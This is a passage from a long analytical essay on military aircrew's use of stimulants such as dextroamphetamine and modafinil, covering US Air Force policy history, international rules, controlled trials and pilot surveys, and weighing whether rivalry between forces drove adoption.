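| Bonné (2003) | 1992 | 1996 |
| The Conversation | 1991 | Five years later |
| Congressional Research Service (2021) | 1996 | 2001 |

The ban most likely began in March 1991. Cornum and colleagues, two of whom were serving officers, wrote closest to the event, and they name the month and describe the message. The order may have taken time to reach the squadrons, since the Air Force appendix, written after the war, still describes Tactical Air Command's drug testing in the present tense.

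The Congressional Research Service's dates can't be right as they stand, because the pills were available during the first year of the suspension it reports. In late 1996 eight F-117 stealth fighters flew for about 18 hours from New Mexico to Kuwait. Colonel Gary Woltering, who led them, recalled in the Air Force magazine Flying Safety (2003) that the flight surgeon had agreed to make go pills available. Woltering took some, and felt the last one wearing off as the aircraft approached the runway in a dust storm, short of fuel.

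The Air Force probably brought the pills back in stages. In January 2000 the Surgeon General of the Navy wrote in the foreword to the Naval Strike and Air Warfare Center's guide that the Air Force had used stimulants and sedatives "off and on" since the Gulf War. That suggests the Air Force permitted the pills for particular operations from 1996, and perhaps adopted a settled policy only in 2001. A staged return would explain why Cornum and colleagues were still arguing against the ban in the spring of 1997, although they may have written their article before the policy changed. The Congressional Research Service left the disputed dates out of its 2025 update.

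### Why the pills came back

Colonel Peter Demitry, the Air Force's assistant deputy surgeon general and a fighter pilot, helped write the new policy. He told Bonné that crews started complaining almost immediately as their flights grew longer. Very long bomber missions then forced the service to "go back and review medical science". According to the Congressional Research Service, the Air Force considered a survey of Gulf War pilots and four placebo-controlled studies before lifting the suspension.

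Bonné connects the return in 1996 with regular bombing raids over the Balkans, but NATO's two main bombing campaigns there took place in 1995 and 1999. Demitry's remark about bombers better fits the 1999 campaign, in which B-2s flew from Missouri to Serbia and back. The flight to Kuwait is a clearer example of what crews faced in 1996. Shanker and Duenwald give two broader reasons for the growing demand: the Air Force had fewer overseas bases, so its pilots flew further, and it preferred to fight at night, when American sensors gave it an advantage.

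The Air Force cited operational need and new evidence when it relaxed its safety norm. Nobody involved mentioned a rival's stimulants. McPeak, whose dislike of the pills had produced the ban, had also left the post in 1994.

Competition still mattered in a wider sense. In the same issue of Flying Safety, John Caldwell, an Air Force fatigue researcher, and Lex Brown, an Air Force doctor, argued that fighting around the clock would leave enemy troops severely sleepy and prone to mistakes, but that American crews could benefit only if they guarded against their own fatigue. In the drug game this advantage is *b*. It would be largest against an enemy with no stimulants, so an enemy's promise to abstain would not remove it.

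The Air Force also defended the tablets on safety grounds, an argument that belongs under *a*. In *Program keeps pilots awake, alert* (Elliott, 2003), Air Force officials said fatigue had contributed to 391 aircraft accidents from 1991 to 2002. An earlier Air Force study, which Shanker and Duenwald cite, counted 101 from 1977 to 1997 but included only the most serious class of accident. Neither total shows how many accidents a tablet would have prevented.

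A small group produced much of the published case for dextroamphetamine. Caldwell ran helicopter trials of the drug for the Army, co-wrote the 1997 article against the ban and then defended the restored policy in Flying Safety. His expertise explains why he did all three, but the studies and the advocacy were therefore not independent.

The Air Force had no peer rival when it relaxed its ban on amphetamine, so a race is an unlikely explanation for the drug's return. However, the episode does not show whether the Air Force would have kept the ban against an enemy whose pilots were taking amphetamine.

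### The rules that replaced the ban

The restored programme required more paperwork than the one McPeak had ended. By January 2003, according to Shanker and Duenwald, flight surgeons could issue go pills for single-pilot fighter flights of more than 8 hours and two-pilot bomber flights of more than 12. Colonel Tom Hyde of the Air Force staff told Elliott that tanker and transport crews did not qualify because commanders could give them extra pilots. Helicopter pilots and maintenance crews did not qualify either. The French army had been more permissive in 1991, when it let its doctors prescribe modafinil to mechanics as well as pilots.

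Aircrew signed a form acknowledging that the Food and Drug Administration had not approved Dexedrine, the brand of dextroamphetamine they took, for managing fatigue. Flight surgeons recorded each pill they issued. Bonné reported that some officers resisted a fixed schedule for taking the drug because they thought pilots needed the freedom to manage their own sleep.

The Air Force seems to have applied the limits strictly, at least in Europe. The chief of aerospace medicine at its European headquarters told the military newspaper Stars and Stripes that the headquarters received about a dozen requests for go pills in a year, against thousands of missions. Most requests were for long flights to or from a deployment. He was defending the programme during the controversy over a fatal 2002 bombing error in Afghanistan, so he had a reason to stress how rarely pilots used the pills.

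### The Navy's slower path

The US Navy faced the same enemies as the Air Force but used stimulants much less. It made amphetamine available to its aviators in Vietnam, and student pilots often took dextroamphetamine with another drug for motion sickness. But it did not take part in the Air Force's Gulf War programme, and its doctors did not approve go pills to counter fatigue until they issued their guide in 2000.

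Approval changed little at first. According to Bonné, naval aviators did not begin using Dexedrine until November 2002, more than a year into the war in Afghanistan. Military.com's *Navy* (2003), citing the *Virginian-Pilot*, reported that Navy pilots had used the pills only three times in two years and that the service was tightening its controls further.

The Navy tightened its rules about two months before the United States invaded Iraq, which is hard to explain if fear of falling behind drove those rules. Publicity is a more likely cause, because lawyers for the two Air Force pilots in the Afghan case were then arguing that go pills might have clouded their judgement.

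Habit may explain part of the difference between the services. Charles Sipe, a retired Navy captain, told Bonné that Cold War patrols in the P-3 Orion normally lasted 10 to 12 hours and nobody ever suggested taking anything. Sipe thought a pill was a bad idea for a pilot who was too tired to fly. The comparison is not entirely fair to the Air Force, because a P-3 carries a large crew and a fighter pilot has no one to hand over to. But the Navy also flies single-seat fighters, and its pilots rarely asked for the drug even after their doctors had approved it.

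### Current American rules

The most recent overview is the Congressional Research Service's briefing of 13 May 2025. It lists two stimulants and three sedatives for aircrew.

| Drug | Use | Army | Navy | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dextroamphetamine | Staying awake | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Modafinil | Staying awake | Not listed | Not listed | Listed |
| Temazepam | Sleeping | Listed | Listed | Listed |
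| Zolpidem | Sleeping | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Zaleplon | Sleeping | Listed | Not listed | Listed |

The Air Force rewrote its policy on fatigue-management drugs in October 2022, in a change to the U.S. Air Force's *Flight and Operational Medicine Program (FOMP)* (2020), the manual for its flight surgeons. Until then its major commands had run separate programmes, which caused confusion when crews deployed between their territories. The change set out who may authorise the drugs and in what situations, and extended the policy to the Space Force. Air Combat Command now takes the medical lead for combat aircraft, Air Mobility Command for transports and tankers, and Air Force Special Operations Command for special warfare troops.

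In 2021 the Congressional Research Service reported that, in all the services, an officer of at least the rank of colonel, or captain in the Navy, had to authorise stimulants in addition to the flight surgeon and the medical chain of command. The Army permits its aviators to use stimulants under a 2003 policy letter. Special operations pilots probably use them more than other Army aviators.

The Air Force as a whole still authorised dextroamphetamine in May 2025, although the Congressional Research Service based its list partly on a 2021 Defense Department study and could have missed a very recent change. AMU Edge, a site run by American Military University, states that the drug is "no longer approved", and Warrior Maven's *Wars Are Rarely Fought Sober* makes the same claim. Both cite the Air Force special operations command's supplement to a general flying regulation, which binds only that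 command. Special operations crews may therefore have lost access to the drug.

Civilian pilots in the United States may not take stimulants, although doctors certified by the Federal Aviation Administration can allow them some sedatives. Airlines also compete, but they all answer to the same regulator, so none can gain by giving its pilots amphetamine.

### Modafinil spreads

The US Air Force approved modafinil for certain missions in 2003. Pilots had tested it in simulator sessions of up to 37 hours. After 24 hours awake, their performance fell by 15–30% on modafinil and by 60–100% without any drug, according to StrategyPage's *Artillery* (2004). Dextroamphetamine worked slightly better, and the Air Force kept it, but modafinil had less potential for abuse. Adding the weaker drug is hard to explain as an attempt to get ahead of a rival.

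Civilian drug approvals are a simpler explanation for the timing. The Food and Drug Administration approved modafinil for the sleep disorder narcolepsy in 1998 and extended the approval in 2003 to people excessively sleepy from night shifts. A pilot over the Atlantic at four in the morning is in a similar condition. France had adopted the drug earlier, but it had a head start because a French company, Laboratoire Lafon, developed modafinil.

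| Country | What is documented | Who takes it |
|---|---|---|
| France | Military use from 1991 | Pilots and mechanics; reportedly the Foreign Legion |
| United States | Air Force approval in 2003 | Crews on certain missions |
| Singapore | Air force approval in 2011 | Aircrew on especially tiring missions |
| India | Air force use by 2018 | Pilots |
| Britain | Reported approval, without a date | The armed forces, according to AMU Edge |
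| Canada | Use by the space agency | Astronauts |

The British entry has the weakest support, because AMU Edge cites no order or regulation for it. Many lists of countries that use modafinil include Canada, but astronauts' use of the drug on the International Space Station is not evidence of a military policy.

Singapore has published its procedure in unusual detail. Its air force uses mathematical models of fatigue to identify missions that will be especially tiring, such as several early starts in a row or flights across time zones. Aircrew may refuse the drug. Those who want it must first pass a ground test:

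1. A briefing covers the drug's effects, how long it lasts and its common side effects.
2. The crew member takes 100 mg at least 8 hours before the usual bedtime, avoiding alcohol and caffeine. Anyone also testing another fatigue drug, such as a sedative, waits at least 24 hours between the two.
3. The next day the crew member fills in a questionnaire about symptoms.
4. A flight surgeon reviews the answers and decides whether the person may use modafinil on operations.

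From September 2011 to September 2018, 243 aircrew took the test and 237 passed. Four of the six who failed had headaches, one had diarrhoea, and one lay awake until six the next morning.

The operational dose is much larger than the test dose. Crews start with 200 mg and can take another 100 mg every eight hours, up to 400 mg in 24 hours. With the half-life of 12.3 hours that Singapore's air force measured, someone who follows that schedule has about 245 mg in the body just after the third dose, ignoring absorption time, which is nearly two and a half times the test dose. The air force's doctors designed the test to catch unusual personal reactions, which can appear at a low dose, so passing it is weaker evidence about side effects that grow with the dose. The air force also forbids anyone to stay awake for more than 48 hours on the drug, and aviators with heart disease or poorly controlled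 blood pressure can't take it.

Singapore adopted modafinil twenty years after France and eight years after the United States, both friendly countries. Its ground test closely resembles the American one. As with Benzedrine among the wartime Allies, the safeguards seem to have spread along with the drug.

### Was the United States alone?

In 2008 Caldwell stated that the United States was the only major power that authorised amphetamine for military operations. The known rules of other countries are consistent with this. France, India and later Singapore turned to modafinil, and the reported British approval is also for modafinil. But the rules of Russia and China, the two countries that would matter most in a race with the United States, are much less well documented. Caldwell's statement also covers only official authorisation, not anything pilots took without permission.

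If Caldwell was right, the United States had no foreign amphetamine programme to match. Even if he was wrong, his statement is evidence of what Americans believed, which matters because a mistaken belief about a rival can start a race. Caldwell had spent years making the case for go pills and could have strengthened it by pointing to rival air forces that issued them, but he described his country as the exception. He was speaking twelve years after the pills came back, so his statement is only indirect evidence of what officials thought in 1996.

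American use does not seem to have led other countries to adopt amphetamine either. Most of the forces with known policies belong to allies or partners, which had little reason to fear American pilots on Dexedrine, so their choice of modafinil is weak evidence about restraint between enemies. It does show that air forces with similarly long flights and tired crews could choose a drug with less potential for abuse while the strongest air force in the world kept amphetamine on its list.

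## Controlled experiments: how much advantage the drugs give

An air force that chooses modafinil or no drug gives up whatever extra performance amphetamine would have brought. In the drug game, much of that extra performance counts toward *b*, the advantage over an enemy, and controlled trials are the best evidence of its size. After a night without sleep, people perform clearly better on stimulants than on a placebo. In rested people, the gain is a few per cent at best. The gain over caffeine, which every enemy already has, is hard to detect in the first hours after a dose.

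### Helicopter pilots kept awake

Much of the flight research comes from John Caldwell, a fatigue scientist who also argued publicly for go pills. *Short-Term Fatigue Management* (Caldwell, 2003) pooled five trials in which 34 US Army helicopter pilots, seven of them women, stayed awake for two long periods. Each pilot took a drug in one period and a placebo in the other, and neither the pilots nor the staff knew which. In four trials the pilots took 10 mg of dextroamphetamine at midnight, 4 a.m. and 8 a.m. In the fifth they took 200 mg of modafinil on a similar schedule. They flew for an hour at a time, from 1 a.m. until the following evening, and by the end had been awake for 34 to 39 hours.

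A computer scored how closely the pilots held their heading, height and speed, on a scale from 0 to 100. They averaged 63.4 on the drugs and 61.8 on placebo. Those averages include three flights before the sleepless night, when the two conditions did not differ. If the whole gap came from the five later flights, it averaged about 2.6 points in them. A pilot loses 20 points each time the error doubles, so a 2.6-point gap means errors were roughly 9% larger on placebo.

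That average difference is modest for a drug with such a reputation, but it doesn't show how bad the worst moments were. Scores on placebo were lowest at nine in the morning, and in a few cases a pilot fell asleep or became too drowsy to finish a manoeuvre. One such lapse near the ground matters more than hours of slightly imprecise flying. Preventing such lapses counts mainly toward *a* in the drug game.

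Dextroamphetamine also made less difference in a trial that used a real helicopter than it did in the simulator. Caldwell's explanation is that the danger of making a mistake in a real aircraft keeps even an untreated pilot alert. Combat might do the same, though the effect may not last through the quiet flight home.

Smaller doses may be enough. Estrada, Kelley and colleagues kept 18 Army pilots awake for 40 hours at a time and compared the effects of three 100 mg doses of modafinil, three 5 mg doses of dextroamphetamine, and placebo. A later Army report cites the trial as an example of modafinil reducing the losses caused by missed sleep.

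### F-117 pilots on modafinil

The effect looks much larger in jet pilots. Caldwell, Caldwell and colleagues (2004), in *The Efficacy of Modafinil for Sustaining Alertness and Simulator Flight Performance*, kept ten F-117 pilots awake for 37 hours and gave them 100 mg of modafinil after 17, 22 and 27 hours. Accuracy in the simulator fell by an average of 27% on modafinil and 82% without it, compared with a flight at 11 p.m. One pilot fell asleep in a turn and lost 848 feet before waking.

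These percentages probably measure growth in error. They can't be the share of ability the pilots lost, because the average fall on one turn without modafinil was 104%. If the scores do measure error, the untreated pilots' errors nearly doubled, which is serious but much less severe than being able to do only a fifth of their job. The losses of 60–100% in press accounts of the Air Force's modafinil tests need the same caution.

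The design was also weaker than in the helicopter trials. Five of the pilots came from an earlier study of untreated fatigue, so their comparison run came first and involved no placebo. The other five took modafinil first and the placebo afterwards. The trial was single-blind, so the staff's expectations could have affected the result. Modafinil still helped on six of the eight manoeuvres, a consistent enough pattern to suggest a real benefit. Caldwell and colleagues recommended it as an addition to dextroamphetamine and warned against using it as a replacement.

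### Why caffeine is the right comparison

Caffeine is legal and cheap, and enemy aircrew probably already drink it. A force with sole access to a stronger drug therefore gains only that drug's advantage over caffeine, which is small if caffeine works nearly as well.

Most trials do not measure the advantage a drug would give over a real rival. Caldwell's helicopter pilots could not have caffeine during the tests, and several began with headaches that the researchers attributed to withdrawal. The placebo flights therefore show how pilots perform when they are both tired and deprived of caffeine. No air force would ban caffeine on a night mission, so the comparison with placebo exaggerates the drug's advantage over a real rival.

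Army scientists at the Walter Reed research institute tested the drugs against caffeine. Wesensten, Belenky and colleagues compared three doses of modafinil with caffeine in *Maintaining alertness and performance during sleep deprivation* (2002) to find out whether modafinil should replace caffeine for sleep-deprived people. Wesensten's team added dextroamphetamine to the comparison in *Performance and alertness effects of caffeine, dextroamphetamine, and modafinil during sleep deprivation* (2005). In that study, forty-eight healthy young adults stayed awake for 85 hours. After 64 hours, groups of twelve took 600 mg of caffeine, 20 mg of dextroamphetamine, 400 mg of modafinil or a placebo.

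All three drugs made people more alert and quicker to react than the placebo did. On tests of executive function, which covers skills such as planning and switching between tasks, caffeine and modafinil improved some scores, while dextroamphetamine seemed to lower others. Dextroamphetamine, which has the greatest potential for abuse, was therefore not clearly better than the other two. However, the 600 mg dose of caffeine was large, equal to four to ten small cups of coffee, and groups of twelve are too small to reveal modest differences between the drugs.

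A Dutch trial comes closer to an ordinary night mission. Wingelaar-Jagt, Bottenheft and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of modafinil and caffeine on night-time vigilance of air force crewmembers*, tested 32 air force personnel, two-thirds of them pilots, who had typically been awake for 17 hours. On three separate nights, the participants took 200 mg of modafinil, 300 mg of caffeine or a placebo at midnight, then did vigilance tests until 8 a.m.

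Modafinil and caffeine both beat the placebo on a simple reaction test from 2 a.m. onwards. Modafinil did better than caffeine on reaction speed only at 6 a.m., and on missed signals and sleepiness only at 8 a.m. This fits caffeine's much shorter half-life. The trial did not test a further dose of caffeine at 4 a.m., which a crew could take.

Participants correctly guessed which capsule they had taken 57% of the time, compared with about a third expected by chance. Wingelaar-Jagt and colleagues concluded that the blinding had worked, but many participants evidently could tell what they had taken, and their expectations may have made both drugs look more effective.

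Other evidence suggests that caffeine is not equal to the other drugs. Wingelaar-Jagt and colleagues report that it had mixed results in flight studies and that some aircrew find caffeine supplements useless, perhaps because they drink so much coffee. Caldwell and colleagues considered caffeine weaker than amphetamine and more likely to cause tremors. They thought it was suitable for about 37 hours without sleep but not for 64.

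The most recent review, *Acute caffeine supplementation as a nutrition-based strategy*, is a 2026 meta-analysis of trials in military personnel. It found that moderate doses helped counter declining vigilance but could not fully make up for lost sleep, and it recommends combining caffeine with short naps and task rotation. Most participants were men from special operations or similarly selected units, so the result may not hold for ordinary troops.

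### A worked example

Calculating modafinil's advantage over caffeine requires average scores for placebo, caffeine and modafinil. The Dutch article plots its averages but doesn't list them. Van Cutsem and colleagues list averages for the Belgian student pilots but did not test caffeine. The table below therefore uses the Belgian figures for placebo and modafinil, and assumes that caffeine provides either half or three-quarters of modafinil's benefit. Each entry is the students' reaction speed as a share of their speed at 10 a.m. the day before.

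| Time | Placebo | Caffeine, if half as good | Caffeine, if three-quarters as good | Modafinil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 a.m. | 89% | 93% | 95% | 98% |
| 4 a.m. | 85% | 91% | 94% | 97% |
| 6 a.m. | 86% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| 8 a.m. | 88% | 92% | 94% | 96% |

At 4 a.m. a force on modafinil would have a lead of about 12 percentage points over an enemy taking nothing. Against an enemy taking caffeine, the lead would be about 6 points on the first assumption and 3 on the second. The Dutch result suggests that the lead over caffeine is small in the first few hours after a dose and larger towards morning.

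Average speed may understate the benefit. In a ten-minute test at 4 a.m., the Belgian students had about 12 lapses (responses slower than half a second) on placebo and 3 on modafinil. The number of lapses on placebo varied widely between students, so a few very sleepy ones probably account for much of the difference. A squadron might get a similar benefit by finding its sleepiest members and letting them sleep.

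In the drug game, caffeine can remove the reason for a race. When *a* = 0, *b* = 3 and *h* = 1, both sides issue the stronger drug and end up worse off. But if caffeine already supplies three-quarters of the benefit at negligible harm, the stronger drug adds only 0.75, which is less than its harm of 1. Each side then does better not to issue it, whatever the other does.

But caffeine can also create a race where there was none. With *a* = 2, *b* = 3 and *h* = 1, a force would issue the drug even without an enemy. If caffeine is three-quarters as good, including at preventing crashes, the stronger drug's added benefits fall to *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.75. A force without a rival would then use only caffeine, but two rivals would each issue the drug, because its total added benefit of 1.25 still exceeds *h*. Both would abstain only if caffeine supplied more than 80% of the benefit. A good substitute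 therefore reduces what a force gives up by abstaining, but may not reduce it enough for restraint to hold without an agreement.

### Rested soldiers

If stimulants gave rested troops a large advantage over their opponents, a force would have reason to issue them every day, not just on long missions. Bartlett doubted in 1941 that Benzedrine could give such an advantage, and modern trials mostly support him. The gain of about 5% that Cornum and colleagues reported for amphetamine comes from studies that began in the late 1940s and 1950s. For modafinil, the 2012 meta-analysis *Cognition Enhancement by Modafinil* found only three studies that met its criteria for military relevance. Together they showed a fairly weak effect on some mental tasks.

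The US Army then ran its own trial, registered as NCT03893032. *Enhancing Operational Performance In Healthy Rested Soldiers with Pharmacological Stimulants* (Kelley, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) reports results from 25 male soldiers who had slept at least six hours. Each took 200 mg of modafinil, 10 mg of mixed amphetamine salts (prescribed for attention deficit disorder) and a placebo on separate days. Two hours after each dose, they did mental tests, shot at 40 targets in a simulator and walked a virtual patrol.

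| Measure | Placebo | Modafinil | Amphetamine salts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate shots per second | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.98* |
| Reaction time, watching for number sequences (fast version) | 433 ms | 421 ms* | 428 ms |
| Reaction time, watching for number sequences (slow version) | 536 ms | 509 ms* | 512 ms |
| Reaction time, switching attention | 1,106 ms | 1,146 ms | 1,072 ms* |
| Danger-seeking score | 47.2 | 45.6 | 49.3 |

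An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from placebo. The soldiers shot about 3% faster on amphetamine, without missing significantly more often. At those rates, a soldier would finish 40 accurate shots 1.3 seconds sooner. Kelley and colleagues were unsure whether a gain of that size would matter in practice. Most of modafinil's benefit on the number task came from one soldier, who had the lowest reasoning score in the group. Neither drug improved reaction times on the virtual patrol, the task most like a soldier's job.

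Kelley and colleagues warned that amphetamine's effect on attitudes to risk might by itself outweigh the benefit. Their figures don't firmly support this, because danger-seeking scores were significantly higher on amphetamine than on modafinil, but not significantly higher than on placebo. The doses were low, so larger ones might produce more benefit, more harm or both.

Other trials of rested people have found equally little. Kelley and colleagues report that amphetamine salts beat placebo on 2 of 31 measures in Cropsey and colleagues' study of 32 students. At the usual threshold for significance, chance alone would produce one or two positive results across 31 unrelated measures.

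### Harder thinking on stimulants

Reaction tests may not measure what matters to someone planning a mission. In *Not so smart?* (2023), Bowman, Coghill and colleagues gave 40 healthy adults problems that take systematic thought. Participants saw 10 or 12 items, each with a weight and a value, and had to choose the most valuable set that a knapsack could hold. They attempted eight problems twice in each of four sessions, after taking 15 mg of dextroamphetamine, 200 mg of modafinil, 30 mg of methylphenidate (another stimulant for attention deficit disorder) or a placebo.

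The drugs made people work harder without making them more successful. On dextroamphetamine, they spent about 19 seconds longer on each problem and moved about seven more items in or out of the knapsack. Modafinil did not significantly change either. Participants found the best answer about half the time, and the drugs did not significantly change that. But on all three drugs, each move added less value because people's choices became more random.

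Participants who were above average on placebo also tended to fall below average on the drugs, and vice versa. If that holds for officers, a commander who gives stimulants to the best planners could be choosing the people whose performance would drop most. Overall, though, the estimated loss in the value of the final answer was only 0.003, apparently on a scale where the best possible answer scores 1. Participants were also not sleep-deprived, so the trial provides little evidence about how the drugs would affect a tired planner who can barely concentrate.

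Results from chess are slightly more favorable. Kelley and colleagues describe a trial by Franke and colleagues in which 39 players took modafinil, methylphenidate, caffeine or placebo. All three drugs made players think longer and lose more games by running out of time. When the researchers excluded those games, players did better on modafinil and methylphenidate than on caffeine or placebo. Together with Bowman's result, this suggests that stimulants lead people to spend more time on a problem, which helps only when they have time to spare and the extra thinking is sound.

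### Overconfidence

A drug that improves performance can still harm a force if people are overconfident while taking it. Baranski and Pigeau's experiment with tired volunteers raised this concern about modafinil. Van Cutsem and colleagues report that a 2004 follow-up with 18 rested men found only a trend towards mild overconfidence.

The Belgian trial is weaker evidence than it seems that modafinil impairs people's judgment of their own performance. On placebo, the students' reaction times had a correlation of −0.35 with their predictions of how they would do and −0.47 with their ratings afterwards. (The correlations are negative because slower times should go with lower ratings, and −1 would be a perfect match.) On modafinil, neither correlation was significant. But modafinil also kept average reaction times almost level through the trial, between 318 and 338 milliseconds, compared with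 326 to 383 on placebo. When performance varies so little, the correlation would shrink even if the students judged themselves as well as before.

Some of the extra confidence was deserved. Seven of the eleven students judged themselves unsafe to fly at least once on placebo, compared with four on modafinil, and they also reacted faster on modafinil. Similarly, the F-117 pilots' confidence fell by 16% on modafinil and 29% without it, and their flying held up better on the drug.

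Caldwell and colleagues wrote that there was "virtually no evidence" that proper doses of amphetamine made people overestimate themselves or take more risks. A trial by Ilieva and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this. According to Kelley and colleagues, the researchers gave amphetamine salts to 46 rested students and found no link between how much the students thought they had improved and how much they actually had. The students judged their own improvement poorly, but the result doesn't prove that they overestimated it.

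The case against modafinil therefore rests mainly on Baranski and Pigeau's original experiment. That case still deserves attention because air forces rely on pilots to report when they are too tired to fly. Officials who judge a drug by its users' reports could also be misled.

### Repeated doses, rare harms and combat

These trials gave a drug for a single day or night and then usually allowed days for it to clear. This isolates the effect of one course of tablets well, but a bomber crew might fly for months. Over that time, tolerance would reduce the drug's benefit and dependence would add to *h*, and neither effect can be detected in trials this short.

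The drugs' effects on the next day are also uncertain. The Belgian students felt sleepier the following afternoon after modafinil than after placebo, although they still reacted faster at 4 p.m. In the 85-hour trial, none of the drugs affected recovery sleep, but *Effects of dextroamphetamine, caffeine and modafinil* (2008) found that dextroamphetamine disturbed it. Timing may explain part of the disagreement, because participants in the 85-hour trial went to bed about 20 hours after their dose. That is two half-lives of dextroamphetamine, so roughly 5 mg of the original 20 mg remained.

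Small trials are also likely to miss rare harms. If a drug causes a dangerous reaction in one pilot in a thousand, researchers testing it on 34 pilots would have about a 3% chance of seeing even one case. They would need about 3,000 pilots to raise that chance to 95%. An air force that issues the drug for years will see such reactions even if its researchers never did. Most of the volunteers were also young, healthy men. The Army's trial of rested soldiers included no women, the Belgian trial included one, and the Dutch trial included five.

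Laboratory trials can reproduce some of the strain of military life, but no ethics board would let researchers add the fear of being killed. In April 2024 a US Army review board approved a double-blind trial of modafinil in soldiers exposed to cold, both when rested and when short of sleep. The trial's ISRCTN registry entry, *Modafinil to optimize the performance of cold-stressed sleep-deprived personnel*, covers aggressive thoughts and risky thinking as well as mental and physical performance. The results would help settle the question about risk that Kelley and colleagues left open, at least for modafinil.

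The hardest inference is from test scores to results in battle. Reacting 12% faster might decide a dogfight but make no difference on an uneventful eight-hour patrol. Preventing a crash is a large benefit, but caffeine, a second pilot or a nap might have prevented it too. Schallhorn (2020), in *Vigilance Aid Use and Aircraft Carrier Landing Performance*, noted that there was still little objective evidence for these drugs in continuous flight operations, six decades after the US Air Force first approved amphetamine. Officials who thought a stimulant would give a rival a decisive advantage would have been going well beyond what the trials had measured.

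## Surveys, accident inquiries and field reports: how the drugs are used

In May 1991, about two months after General McPeak ended the use of go pills, medical staff at Tactical Air Command asked fighter pilots who had deployed for the Gulf War whether they had taken the pills. Surveys show how many pilots take a stimulant in a real war when they have a choice, but they are a poor way to measure how well it works because they rely on users' opinions.

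### The Gulf War survey

The survey was anonymous, and 464 pilots replied, about 43% of those asked. In the Air Force appendix that the U.S. Department of Defense released, 65% of respondents reported taking go pills during the deployment to the Gulf and 57% during the fighting. Among those who took the drug in combat, 17% did so routinely, 58% occasionally and 25% only once. Military.com's *Navy* overstates heavy use by presenting the 17% and 58% as shares of all Air Force pilots. Only about 10% of all respondents were routine users.

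The command had asked about 1,080 pilots, so more than 600 did not reply. The true rate could have been anywhere from about 25%, if none of them took the drug in combat, to about 81%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the pilots who replied may not have been typical. The ban was new, so pilots who wanted the pills back had a reason to answer, while others may have preferred not to admit taking amphetamine even on an anonymous form. If the pilots who didn't reply took the drug half as often as those who did, the true rate was about 41%.

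Of the pilots who took go pills in combat, 61% (about 35% of all respondents) called them essential to the mission. In the published account, *The use of amphetamines in U.S. Air Force tactical operations*, Emonson and Vanderbeek (1995) report less precisely that 58–61% of users considered the drug "beneficial or essential". They also conclude that it made flying safer, but this goes beyond their evidence because they asked pilots for their opinions and did not compare how well they flew.

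The appendix states that pilots reported no adverse side effects, but then lists four suspected ones. One pilot had nausea, two were jittery, and one became disoriented while flying on instruments. Four cases among roughly 264 users is a low rate, but a pilot disoriented in cloud can easily crash. A survey of returning pilots would also miss anyone who died from such a reaction.

### Same enemy, different squadrons

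Use during the fighting ranged from 3% of pilots in one unit to 96% in another. Small samples can't explain a gap that wide. At least 29 pilots must have replied in the 3% unit, because one user among fewer replies would round to 4% or more. With 29 replies, chance alone would rarely put a unit's figure below 39% or above 75%.

Rivalry with Iraq cannot explain the gap either, because every unit was fighting Iraq in the same weeks. The appendix links use closely to mission demands and pilot fatigue, with the highest rates in units that flew long combat air patrols. Pilots typically flew for six to eight hours and often went up two or three times in succession. Among those who replied, 38% had duty days of more than 14 hours, and 23% got less than six hours' rest between duty days. They thought the riskiest times were during tanker refuelling and on the way home after a strike.

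Use also depended on local commanders. Some were so alarmed by what they saw as growing addiction that they ordered their pilots not to take the pills, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Air Force May Have A Bitter Pill To Swallow* (2003). They gave these orders during a war, while pilots in neighbouring squadrons took the drug. The appendix doesn't name the unit with 3%, so it may have had short missions, a cautious commander or both.

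This comparison explains who took the pills, but not why the Air Force offered them. Competition with Iraq could have raised use by the same amount in every unit without changing the gap between units. But more pilots took the drug while deploying to the Gulf, when the main problem was staying awake on a very long flight, than during the war itself, as one would expect if fatigue mattered more than the enemy.

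### Bomber crews who could nap

B-2 pilots in the 2003 invasion of Iraq took more stimulants on shorter flights than on longer ones, the opposite of what one would expect if fatigue drives use. *Dextroamphetamine use during B-2 combat missions* covers 75 pilots and 94 sorties from two bases.

| Average flight | Sorties on which pilots took dextroamphetamine | Sorties on which pilots napped |
|---|---|---|
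| 16.9 hours | 97% | 13% |
| 35.3 hours | 58% | 94% |

Pilots on the longer flights took the drug less often because they could usually sleep on board. Those on the shorter flights had little chance to nap, so they took a pill instead. Both groups were fighting the same enemy, and a pilot's age and bomber experience made no difference. The figures still fit the fatigue explanation if fatigue means time awake without a chance to sleep, rather than hours in the air. They also suggest that crews in combat will take less of a stimulant when they have a good alternative, even though 97% of those who took it said it helped.

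### An F-16 squadron in 2002

The most detailed account of everyday use comes from a flight surgeon who questioned the F-16 pilots in her care at the end of a three-month deployment to Southwest Asia. *Fatigue and Use of Go/NoGo Pills in F-16 Pilots* (Schultz and Miller, 2004) reports that 16 of the 19 pilots who replied took dextroamphetamine on long flights. All 16 took it on the way home or before landing, as she had advised. But 16 of the 19 respondents also said they could fly a long mission without it. Most users in 1991 had called the drug essential, but the two surveys asked different questions, and pilots may call a pill essential when they mean it makes a hard flight much safer.

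The pilots took their pills less systematically than the Air Force's rules might suggest. Eleven decided during the flight when to take one, and only six planned ahead. Schultz and Miller considered deciding in flight a poor way to manage risk, because it left a tired pilot to judge his own fatigue. Command policy let a pilot take a second tablet if the first had not worked after 15 minutes, and half of the 18 pilots who answered the question had done so at least sometimes. Since the drug takes 45 to 60 minutes to act, many were probably doubling the dose before they could tell whether the first tablet was enough.

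Stimulant use also led to more sedative use. Seven of the 16 users had trouble sleeping afterwards, and ten had at least once taken a sleeping pill after a flight on dextroamphetamine. Fourteen pilots had taken more than one sleeping pill within 24 hours. But the flight surgeons on the deployment were stricter than required about the sedative zolpidem. They enforced a 12-hour wait between taking it and flying because they had not heard that the Air Force had cut the requirement to 6 hours.

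Much of the fatigue came from how missions were planned. Higher headquarters changed them almost daily, and every pilot switched between sleeping by day and by night, some weekly and others daily. One man said he slept either four hours or ten. Another asked the flight surgeon whether it was normal to fall asleep the moment he sat down. Schultz and Miller recommended teaching headquarters how much harm late changes did. Until that happened, go pills were partly making up for bad scheduling, a danger Cornum and colleagues had acknowledged.

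The survey has clear weaknesses. The flight surgeon had no research experience, wrote her own questions and supplied the drugs she was asking about, so pilots may have told her what they thought she wanted to hear. She believed they were more exhausted than they admitted. But she got answers from almost an entire squadron, so non-response is a much smaller problem than it was in 1991.

### Where pilots rarely take the pills

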